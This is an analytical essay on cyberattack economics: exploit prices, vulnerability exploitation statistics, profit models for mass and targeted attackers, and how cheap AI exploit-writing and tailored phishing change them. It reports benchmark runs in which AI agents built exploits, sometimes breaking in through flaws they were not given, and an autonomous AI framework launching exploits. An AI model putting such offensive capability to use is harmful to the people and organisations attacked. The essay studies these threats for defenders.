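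The maxim is close to backwards for a target with several layers. If an attacker needs a working flaw in each of three layers, and has a 50% chance of having one for any given layer, the chance of having all three is 12.5%. A defender who fixes any one of those flaws stops the attack until the attacker finds a replacement. But many targets have only one layer. Security and networking appliances made up about half of the business products in Google's review, and Charrier and colleagues found that basic mistakes, such as failing to check input, were still common in them. Some of these mistakes let an attacker run commands reliably without any of the memory work listed above.

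### What buyers paid for exploits

Exploit prices give some idea of how scarce working exploits have been. The iPhone reportedly topped the 2024 price list of the exploit buyer Crowdfense, at $5–7 million per zero-day. An Android zero-day could earn its seller as much as $5 million, one in Apple's Safari browser $3.5 million and one in Chrome $3 million, while the range for WhatsApp or iMessage was $3–5 million. Pesoli and colleagues stress that these prices were for exclusive, working exploits. The highest prices were for exploits that worked remotely, required no click from the victim and were hard to detect.

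A government may pay a great deal for secrecy and good timing, so a high price does not prove that an exploit was expensive to write. Google also pays for V8 exploits, but according to Lee and Brumley it offers $10,000 to the first person to exploit a given flaw, even if the flaw is already public. Much of the gap between $10,000 and $3 million must reflect secrecy, exclusivity and the extra steps a complete attack needs. The trend in prices is better evidence of difficulty. Prices multiplied as the big manufacturers strengthened their products, and people in the trade said this was because exploitation had become more complex and took longer. All of this predates the AI systems that can write exploits, so the 2024 list is best read as a record of past scarcity.

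### The attacker who avoids work

Most criminals never pay such prices, because they can use flaws that are already public, and they ignore nearly all of those too. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier findings that attacks on the web involved about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then in the databases. That rate, one in 500, is hard to reconcile with the standard threat model, which assumes a tireless attacker.

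Their explanation is that attackers are "work-averse" and do not build a new exploit while an old one still brings in enough. The model describes mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines and often get their exploits from a shared underground market. It does not cover spies who pick one valuable target and do whatever is necessary to get in.

Suppose an attacker's current exploit works on *M* machines, and their owners install patches at a rate *λ*. After time *t*, the exploit still works on

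*M* e^(−*λt*)

of them. The exploit was expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to keep using, so the attacker has little reason to abandon it as the number shrinks.

A new exploit has a fixed cost *C*, and the attacker gains only from the *m* machines it can reach that the old one cannot. If each machine earns *r* a year and the attacker discounts future income at a rate *δ*, a newly reached machine is worth *r*/(*λ* + *δ*), because patching and impatience both reduce its value. In simplified form, the attacker builds the new exploit if

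*m* × *r* / (*λ* + *δ*) > *C*

and otherwise waits. For example, suppose a machine earns $5 a year, owners patch 90% of machines within six months, and the attacker discounts at 10% a year. Each new machine is then worth about $1.06. If the exploit costs $100,000, the attacker will wait until it would add about 94,000 machines. That moment may come as owners patch the old flaw, since more and more of the machines open to the new exploit will be closed to the old one.

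Allodi and colleagues derive three main predictions:

- Mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a piece of software. A second flaw in the same version affects the same machines, so an exploit for it adds almost nothing.
- They will mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, because these have a lower *C*.
- They will be slow to adopt new exploits. Using discount rates common in economics, the model puts the wait at no less than roughly 100 to 400 days. This figure comes from assumed discount rates, since nobody had measured what the exploits cost.

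The tireless attacker of the maxim is a special case of the model, in which *C* falls to zero.

### The test on recorded attacks

To test the predictions, Allodi and colleagues used data they collected in July 2013 from the antivirus company Symantec. The data covered more than a million machines for up to three years. The 2.3 million observations are pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, drawn from 1,573 distinct attack signatures, although the paper's title refers to two million signatures. For each pair, the data include the vulnerability each attack used and the number of days between them.

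If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually use the same vulnerability as the first. It should less often use a different vulnerability in a different version of the software, and almost never a different vulnerability in the same version. Repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common in all four software categories. The rest of the predicted order held clearly only for browser plug-ins. Office-type software had no attacks of the other two kinds, so it gave no evidence about their order, and for servers the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

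Contrary to the prediction, Internet Explorer received more attacks on a second flaw in the same version than on flaws in other versions. A single pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7 accounted for the whole reversal. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit therefore cost almost nothing, and the model allows attackers to use a second flaw when *C* is close to zero. Allodi and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it supports the model less than a successful prediction would, but the case is rare evidence of how mass attackers behave when exploits become nearly free.

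The evidence for slow adoption is stronger. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Some of this persistence may not result from anyone choosing to wait, since a worm can keep spreading for years after its makers lose interest.

The evidence that attackers prefer easy flaws is only indirect. Allodi and colleagues found that when the second attack used an easily exploited flaw, it reached 20–38% fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. This fits their model, in which a cheaper exploit needs fewer victims to recover its cost, but it doesn't show that attackers mostly choose easy flaws. Nearly all the estimated effects were in the predicted direction, although the standard regressions explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number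 of machines attacked.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that only a few people can write reliable exploits and they have no time to write more. They consider this unlikely because many sellers compete in the underground markets. Which explanation was right mattered little to a defender in 2013, because most flaws never became mass attacks either way. It matters more once a machine can write exploits, because attackers who had the motivation but not the skill would no longer be held back.

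### How many flaws attackers use now

More recent counts also show that attackers use a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), flaws with evidence of use in a real attack. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 KEVs in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published CVEs grew by 45%. New KEVs amounted to 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

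Garrity also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, and only one of those to an attack.

The figures on how quickly flaws are exploited are mixed. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of KEVs with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. About 200 flaws became KEVs within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025.

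Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a more worrying conclusion in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). In *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, Markovic (2026) reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

| | VulnCheck, January–June 2026 | Google, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
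| Exploited vulnerabilities | 495 | 141 |
| Average per month | 83 | 18 |
| As a share of new CVEs | 1.4% | 0.23% |
| Growth | 10% on the previous six months | about 70% on the monthly average for 2025 |

The companies evidently count different things. VulnCheck draws on reports from dozens of outside organisations, and a third of its KEVs were in systems for managing websites, largely because of WordPress add-ons. But the companies agree that attackers use only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue.

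The number of zero-days used in attacks is small. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They attributed only nine of the 90 to groups seeking money, as one would expect if most criminals avoid the cost of new exploits. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the average has risen from eight a month to 11 so far in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. Google attributed most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public.

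### What a falling share can hide

Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI's ability to find flaws, relative to the evidence so far. As the economists would predict, the figures show that known flaws can surge without an equal surge in attacks. The figures are much weaker evidence that the danger is falling.

If defenders use AI to catalogue thousands of flaws that no attacker would have touched, the share of known flaws that attackers exploit falls, but nobody is safer. The number of exploited flaws rose in both sets of data. It rose most steeply among those that Google rates as high risk, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or about four times as many a month. Greig (2026) quotes a Google analyst as saying that exploits for such flaws should be highly reliable and usually work on a wide scale.

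Evidence of exploitation also arrives late, as Garrity acknowledges. Half of the new KEVs took more than 80 days to get on the list, so many flaws published in the spring of 2026 had barely had time to appear by the end of June. When the number of CVEs grows this fast, the count of exploited flaws will look low in comparison, because it partly reflects earlier months when fewer CVEs were published. The same growth could account for some of the drop in the median time, because a list with more recently published flaws will have a shorter median even if attackers work no faster.

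Some exploitation is never detected. Most routers and security appliances can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on ordinary computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is probably too low. They also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding attacks on browsers. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, but the decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of its 495 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs).

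Defenders found and disclosed the 1,061 flaws in this sample, and presumably fixed many of them before attackers knew about them. Only 14 were exploited, but that may reflect prompt patching rather than any difficulty in exploiting them. The sample also leaves out any flaws that criminals found with AI and kept to themselves.

Garrity's comparison between the 1.3% and the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities is also loose, because the 1.4% includes new attacks on old flaws, whereas the AI-found flaws are presumably mostly recent. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 200 of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year, or 0.6%, became KEVs within a month. AI-found flaws could therefore be attracting more attacks than other flaws of the same age. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, though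 it thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their AI systems. One attacker was using such a flaw, in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within a week.

A small share of vulnerabilities can also do a great deal of harm. Pesoli and colleagues cite two industry reports from 2025 in which attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and in 33% of investigated intrusions with a known starting point. A campaign that adds only one or two zero-days to an annual count can affect many organisations. In 2025, criminals exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations.

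VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers are using, and the finding that only a few matter makes that data more valuable. Google also sells threat intelligence, and alarming figures presumably help sales. This doesn't show that the counts are wrong, but figures from a source with no commercial interest in the results would help.

### When AI writes the exploit

The work-averse model assumes that exploits take a lot of work to build, and AI is reducing that work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 real vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. For each vulnerability, an agent received a description and an input that triggered the flaw, and had two hours to build a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the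 successful tasks with the defences on, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, so each working exploit cost about $260. Dividing the total by only the 21 exploits that also worked against the defences gives about $1,500 each, excluding the repeat runs. These exploits were not what Crowdfense wanted, since the agents started with a known flaw and did not have to stay hidden or assemble a complete chain. For a mass attacker, however, the relevant comparison is with the cost of adapting a known flaw. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of an exploit from $100,000 to $1,500 would lower the break-even point from 94,000 new machines to about 1,400.

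The agents also broke in through flaws that nobody had pointed out to them, 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it had been given, but occasionally it gave up on the original and searched elsewhere. The maxim describes these cases well, since a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

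Lee and Brumley set a harder test, with 41 known V8 flaws and all the engine's usual defences on, though they also gave the models the patches. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. The Decoder reports that it exploited 21 when a person gave occasional hints. The eight public models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on a single flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own software. Epoch AI, a research group, called Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, partly hidden in earlier tests because models were already scoring close to the maximum.

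The gap between private and public models soon narrowed. According to an OpenAI comparison repeated in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, the widely available GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for its successor, Mythos 5. These scores presumably measure progress through the tiers, since Mythos Preview had taken full control on only about half of the flaws. V8 is also an unusually hard target. Bugcrowd, where Brumley works, thinks public models could probably already fully exploit less protected software when GPT-5.5 was the best public model.

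In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google inferred that AI was involved from signs in the code such as textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but its mistakes in implementing the attack probably interfered. Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its own discovery of the exploit may have prevented the campaign, so the mistakes may not be the whole explanation. An attacker using this kind of bypass would also normally need a password, so one flaw would again not be enough.

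*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an AI framework that wrote and launched exploits with no human involvement. The framework targeted flaws that already had patches, which suggests that even an automated attacker may start with the cheapest exploits.

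## Why an attack must pay, and how that protects most people

Even with a cheap exploit, attackers earn nothing until they choose victims and get money out of them. These are the third and fifth stages of an attack, and the difficulty of both may explain why so many careless people come to no harm.

### The careless majority

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts with alarming survey figures. About 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Another source reported that 80% of users were running an unpatched version of Flash, a browser plug-in. Yet the paper also cites estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked in a given year. Even if every victim came from the 20% who had used a pet's name or a date, at least three quarters of that group would escape that year.

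Most careless users escape partly because there aren't enough criminals to attack them all. Herley later pointed out that even two million criminals would each have a thousand internet users to deal with. A criminal who spent a day on each user would need almost three years.

The 5% covers only hijacked accounts, and other intrusions can go unnoticed. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that someone who secretly uses a stranger's computer to send spam may make money without costing the owner anything. So the puzzle is why so few people suffer harm when attackers could harm so many.

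### One user, many attacks; one attack, many users

Their model begins with a single user. Suppose there are *Q* ways to attack her account, such as guessing the password or tricking her into revealing it. If somebody tries attack *k*, it works with probability *p*ₖ, which falls as she puts more effort, *e*ₖ, into defending against it. A successful attack costs her *L*, unless her bank or other service provider stops the fraud, which happens with probability *s*. Her expected loss, including the effort, is

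(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_Q)] × *L* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_Q).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of several routes is open, so the maxim describes her position well if somebody is determined to try them all.

The attacker has a different calculation. He picks one attack and tries it on *N* people. Let *p*ᵢ now be the probability that person *i* falls for that particular attack, *G*ᵢ what the attacker would gain from that person, and *C*(*N*) the cost of reaching all *N*. The expected profit is

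(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*_N*G*_N) − *C*(*N*).

A user's total risk comes from all possible attacks, but an attacker wants the one that earns the most across all users. That may not be the attack a particular user is most vulnerable to, so someone with an unusual weakness is safe as long as no attacker finds it worth trying to exploit that weakness in everyone.

An attacker who cares about only one person compares (1 − *s*)*pG* with *C*(1), the cost of attacking that person alone, and looks for the weakest link in that person's defenses. No attacker can afford to treat everyone this way, because *C*(1) is far more than *C*(*N*)/*N*, the cost per person of attacking *N* people together. In one of Florêncio and Herley's illustrations, $100 might be enough to send spam to 350 million people, but $1 would not be enough to reach 3.5 million.

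### Sum-of-effort defence

The economist Varian distinguished these kinds of defence in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on Jack Hirshleifer's work from 1983. He imagined a wall around a city. If the wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, the defence is sum-of-effort, which Varian called "total effort". If the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, the defence is weakest-link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the defence depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

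Varian showed that when some people find the work harder than others, adding more people makes a sum-of-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, and in a sum-of-effort system that person's work protects everybody. It is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard, and in a weakest-link system that person's low effort limits how reliable the whole system can be.

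An attacker who targets a whole population faces something close to a sum-of-effort defence, because each person's care reduces the total the attack can earn. The exception is that extra effort by somebody who is already immune makes no difference. The attacker must then get past the bank, whose fraud checks are a best-shot defence because one check that catches the transfer is enough. A bank that improves its checks protects every customer against every attack. Florêncio and Herley think this probably does more good than anything the customers could do themselves.

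Careless users benefit when everyone else is careful. Florêncio and Herley imagine that all users but one adopt strong passwords, while the last uses "abcdefg" for every account. Guessing passwords would then earn so little that attackers would stop trying, and she would be safe despite her weak password. She could lose that safety if other people became careless or the attack became cheaper, even if her own habits stayed the same.

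### A million dogs' names

If a customer has $100 in the bank and uses her dog's name as the password, an attacker who knows the name can easily take the money. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people choose such a password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. All three hold for one person in a million, so the attacker has to try a million people to get $100, or a hundredth of a cent per person.

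An attack this simple would also attract rivals, who would all get into the same accounts. If 100 attackers try it, their average share falls to $1 per million people.

These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that they are independent. People who post their dog's name online may well be the same people who use it as a password. If everyone with such a password also had a dog whose name was easy to find, the return would be a hundred times higher, or $10,000 per million people. The figure of 100 rivals is also doubtful, since few criminals would attempt an attack that earns so little, but even an attacker with no rivals would earn only $100 for researching a million people.

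A similar calculation for reused passwords depends more heavily on its assumptions. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords, 1% of them also work at the owner's bank, and the attacker can find the bank username for 1% of the owners. The chance of getting into one bank account is then about one in ten. But many websites use an email address as the username. On those sites the attacker could find nearly all the usernames, and the same 1,000 passwords would open about ten accounts. Trying leaked passwords on other sites has become a standard mass attack.

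Both examples depend on how many people share a weakness and how cheaply a program can find them. The ten most common passwords in one leaked list covered about 2% of accounts, and trying them requires no research. Florêncio and Herley conclude that diversity matters more than strength, so people can get away with bad passwords as long as they don't all choose the same ones.

### The profit condition

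Herley reduced the argument to one condition. For an attacker who wants money, the average gain must exceed the average cost:

E{*G*} − *C* > 0.

The average includes failed attempts, and *C* includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into money. The condition constrains the attacker unless the prize is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. Herley argued that the cost is never quite zero. If it were, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic, and criminals would exhaust every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared.

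The way costs grow matters as much as their size. Herley called an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost:

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*).

Mass phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are scalable. Non-scalable attacks have costs proportional to the number of people attacked, usually because each victim requires individual work. Examples include guessing a password from what one knows about its owner and spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to the recipient. Some frauds combine the two types. An email about a Nigerian prince's fortune goes to millions of people, but the fraudster then has to manipulate each person who replies.

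Everyone sees scalable attacks, but Herley considered them a minority of attack types, because any step that a program cannot fully automate makes an attack's cost grow with the number of victims. Scalable attacks also have a drawback for the attacker, since a message that reaches millions of people alerts defenders to the scheme and gives other criminals the idea.

Attackers who target people individually reach far fewer of them than those who attack in bulk, so they have to earn more from each one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), where Herley first drew this distinction, explains that individual targeting pays only when value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are.

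### Picking a victim

Attackers find it hard to identify good targets, meaning people on whom an attack would succeed and bring in more than it cost. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a good target, and that one attack in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even. Attacking people at random would lose money, so the attacker looks for signs of a good target, such as a person's occupation or postcode. Bayes' theorem shows how informative a sign must be. The odds that someone with the sign is a good target equal the original odds multiplied by the sign's frequency among good targets and divided by its frequency among everyone else.

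1. The original odds are 1 to 9,999.
2. A success rate of one in 20 means odds of 1 to 19.
3. The sign must therefore be 9,999/19, or about 526, times as common among good targets.

Herley used an approximation for rare targets, which divides 1/20 by 1/10,000 and gives 500.

Few tests are that good. Herley cites figures for mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and give a false alarm for about 6.5% of women without cancer. A positive result is therefore about 14.5 times as common among women who have the disease as among those who don't. A sign that accurate would raise the attacker's success rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 690, still far short of one in 20.

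Good targets are harder to pick out when they are rarer. Signs that give an attacker a 90% chance of success when one person in 100 is a good target give only about 0.9% when one in 100,000 is. (Herley's article has 0.09%, apparently a slip.) The attacker can compensate by attacking only the people who show the strongest signs, but then he misses most of the good targets. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is a good target and the attacker needs one attack in ten to succeed, so he can attack fewer than 1% of the good targets. To learn which signs are reliable, he would also need many past victims to study, which he can't get until he knows how to find good targets.

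Defenders can make attacks less profitable. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of Herley's article, suggests creating fake online bank accounts that look promising to attackers and waste their time. The fake accounts would protect real customers even if the bank never caught anyone.

### Access is not money

A thief with a bank password still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive a transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule can receive only one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. Herley therefore thought the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords. Stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar, and a thousand hijacked computers for $100 to $180.

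Those figures are more than a decade old, and criminals can now also use cryptocurrency to receive payments that banks cannot reverse. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that by 2025 average ransomware payouts had passed $2 million and gangs were favouring high-profile victims.

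Defrauding individuals also brings in more money than Herley suggests. He cited an estimate that all the world's spammers earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, cite fraud losses of $12.5 billion among American consumers in 2024. Total fraud losses and spam revenue are different measures, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. Fraudsters presumably got much of that money by persuading people to send it, which doesn't require breaking into an account.

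### Whom the argument leaves out

The profit condition explains why the average user escapes harm, but it offers little protection to somebody who is visibly rich, because a criminal may find it worth paying *C*(1) and looking for that person's weakest link. Florêncio and Herley also limited their model to consumers and excluded attackers who value a target beyond its market price, such as personal enemies and spies. A small share of users can still be many victims, since 5% of two billion users is 100 million people.

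Some attackers don't want money. Intruders spent hours getting into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly, and Herley thought that anyone trying to profit from the break-in would have been disappointed. The profit condition gives no protection against such people, a government, or an AI system pursuing its own goal.

For most people, this protection lasts only as long as attacks stay expensive. Suppose a fraud requires individual research on each target, works 1% of the time and brings in $2,000 when it does. Each attempt brings in $20 on average. If the research and correspondence cost $50 per target, the attacker loses an average of $30 per attempt and gives up. If they cost $5, he makes an average of $15, even though the targets are no more careless than before and 99 attempts in 100 still fail.

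The change is also abrupt. If the cost per target falls from $21 to $19, a fraud that didn't pay becomes worth trying on every similar target. These people all lose the protection they had, mostly without knowing it, from the attack being unprofitable.

Varian found a similar switch in a small model of one defender and one attacker, in which each side weighs the cost of effort against what it stands to gain. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker's cost is lower relative to his gain, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. A technology that lowers only the attacker's costs can therefore force a defender from just enough effort to maximum effort.

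### What AI does to each term

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would soon have this effect. Attackers have had to choose between breadth, meaning a crude attack on millions of people, and depth, meaning a careful attack on one valuable target. A model that can read and adapt to each victim's circumstances could offer both. They wrote the value of an attack as

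profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The last term explains why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. To see whether AI could change this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Only one of the developers they contacted replied and fixed the problem.

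The scan cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which Carlini and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive for an attacker. The margin may have been narrower than that suggests, because a $90 exploit that reaches 1,000 people has to earn only 9 cents from each, and the hijacked computers Herley discusses sold for 10 to 18 cents apiece. But control of a browser extension is usually worth less than control of a computer. The $90 also excludes the human work of checking the reports and the cost of writing an exploit, which the model could not yet do. Models can now do much of that work, although Pesoli and colleagues caution that the price of a complete, reliable exploit does not fall to the cost of running the model.

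AI could also raise the profit from each victim. Ordinary ransomware demands payment for the return of files, because almost everyone wants their files back. Some victims may have secrets they would pay more to protect, but nobody could afford to pay people to read everything on a million computers to find them. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for such secrets in the now-public emails of 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The model described everyone each employee wrote to and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague.

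Reading all the mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars each. Carlini and colleagues thought their attacks were probably all still too expensive to be profitable, but that this would not last. They cited estimates that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen 9- to 900-fold in three years. Even a ninefold fall would cut the cost of the $50 job in the earlier example to less than $6.

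Another of their experiments, designed to look for private information, also bears on how attackers choose targets. A model searched a million random images from a public collection for sensitive financial details. It flagged 210, of which 12 were genuine. Even if it found only one in ten of the sensitive images, it would have flagged them about 500 times as often as other images, which is as good a sign as Herley's attacker needs. Spotting a bank statement in a photograph is easier than judging who will fall for a fraud, so this doesn't show that AI has solved the attacker's problem. But Herley had assumed that signs were cheap to gather but good ones were hard to find. Here the signs were good but expensive to gather. At about a cent per image, each genuine find cost more than $800, though that cost falls as models get cheaper.

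Later estimates of the cost per target are much lower. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that a model can write a phishing email tailored to its recipient for $0.002 to $0.004. Spear phishing is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because its cost grows with the number of recipients, and it is about 10,000 times as expensive per person as the bulk spam in Florêncio and Herley's illustration. But tailored emails to a million people cost only about $3,000, so criminals may be able to afford an attack on that scale even if it is non-scalable by definition.

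*Ransomware 3.0* describes a research prototype in which a language model runs a ransomware attack for about $0.70 per complete run. The paper argues that this would make smaller victims, once unprofitable, worth attacking. A criminal whose only cost was $0.70 per attempt would break even if about one attempt in 700 brought in $500. But the $0.70 covers only the use of the model, and somebody would still have to collect the payment and launder it.

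Lower costs alone do not make every unprofitable attack profitable. If researching a person's dog cost about as much as writing a tailored email, attacking a million people would cost $3,000 and yield $100. AI would help attackers more by finding information that simpler programs miss. If it could find the dog's name for 10% of people and the bank username for 10%, instead of 1% each, the same million people would yield $10,000, and the attack would be profitable, at least until rivals arrived.

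### Competition, defenders and cashing out

Rivals would arrive, and the attackers would then have to share victims, as Florêncio and Herley point out. In the $2,000 example, each target is worth $20 on average. Four attackers can share the same victims before the profit disappears if each attempt costs $5, and forty can if it costs 50 cents.

Competition limits what each criminal earns, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. A victim loses the same $2,000 whether one gang takes it or four divide it. Competition makes people safer only if it drives attackers out altogether, and when attempts cost little, some can afford to stay.

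Alert defenders do more good, because they reduce the total available to steal. If the bank stops three quarters of the frauds in the example, the average gain falls from $20 to $5, and an attacker who pays $5 per target no longer profits. Against an attacker who pays a third of a cent per target, the bank would have to stop more than 99.98% of the frauds to remove the profit. Every fraud it stops still saves a customer money, but fraud detection is less of a deterrent as the cost of an attempt approaches zero.

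Cashing out may be the hardest limit for attackers to overcome. If a gang's mules can empty only ten accounts a week, a hundred stolen passwords a week are worth no more than ten. Extortion avoids this problem because the victim makes the payment, but the experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) largely agreed that the size of a ransom depends more on the victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication. They were considering companies with revenues of $10–50 million. They expected AI to help attackers somewhat, for instance by finding the most damaging files to threaten to publish, but they estimated only a modest effect even for highly capable AI.

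Criminals' own discussions partly support this account. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. It found early use of AI in some romance scams and in large-scale, low-profit schemes that were already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results and running social media bots, but little sign of wider disruption. Unskilled criminals got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they needed. The paper also reports encouraging evidence that the models' safeguards and economic saturation were preventing new harms from growing.

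They identify the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. AI may lower that barrier, since the most disruptive uses they found were in logistics and automation.

Sundriyal and colleagues sorted nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum, into six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI was spreading quickly in the communities that share knowledge, but had largely not reached the operational stages. The communities for attacking banks and laundering money together account for less than 5% of the posts and comments, so they would produce few mentions of AI even if their members used it. Money launderers may also have good reasons not to discuss their methods on a forum.

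The forum data were also collected too early to show much effect from the stronger models of 2026. Sundriyal and colleagues stopped collecting posts in January of that year, and Hughes and colleagues published in March. Hughes and colleagues also excluded organised crime groups and governments, which may adopt new tools sooner. The two studies are good evidence that cheap AI did not transform ordinary cybercrime at once, but criminals, like legitimate businesses, often take years to work out how to use a new technology.

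AI may weaken one of Herley's limits on attackers without lowering their costs. Mass attacks used to be easy to notice because millions of people received the same message, and one suspicious recipient could warn the rest. If a model writes a different message to each person, a warning about one helps less with the others. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that fake login pages are harder to detect when a model designs each one separately. The attacker can then reach as many people as a spammer while attracting less attention, at least until the theft begins.

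## Getting through every step without being noticed

An intruder in a company's network usually leaves traces before stealing anything. Somebody could notice the intruder getting in, finding the valuable data or copying it out. Staying hidden throughout is the fourth stage of an attack, and its difficulty has inspired a reply that reverses the maxim's wording.

### The maxim reversed

In 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich contrasted the defender's dilemma with what he called the "intruder's dilemma" on his blog, TaoSecurity. He wrote that a defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. An intruder who takes over more machines leaves more signs, so somebody is more likely to notice. Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, calls the same idea the "attacker's dilemma". He argues that attackers have to get the whole attack right, while "Defenders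 only need to detect once."

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin had already worked out a detailed version at the defence company Lockheed Martin, published as *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). Their "kill chain" divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, remote control and whatever the intruder came to do. Blocking any one phase stops the intrusion. They concluded that even well-funded, persistent intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

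Suppose an attack takes *k* steps and the defender has a probability *q* of detecting each one. If the detections are independent, the intruder finishes unseen with probability

(1 − *q*)^*k*.

If an intruder must take eight steps and each carries an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The defender would catch about five out of six intruders, despite an 80% chance of missing each step.

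The number of steps depends partly on how the attack is described. Dividing the same attack into sixteen smaller steps would give the defender no new chances to notice it, because the probability of detection at each step would fall to about 11%. The 17% chance of finishing unseen applies to a single attempt. An intruder who can start afresh after each failure has a 52% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts.

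### One formula for both slogans

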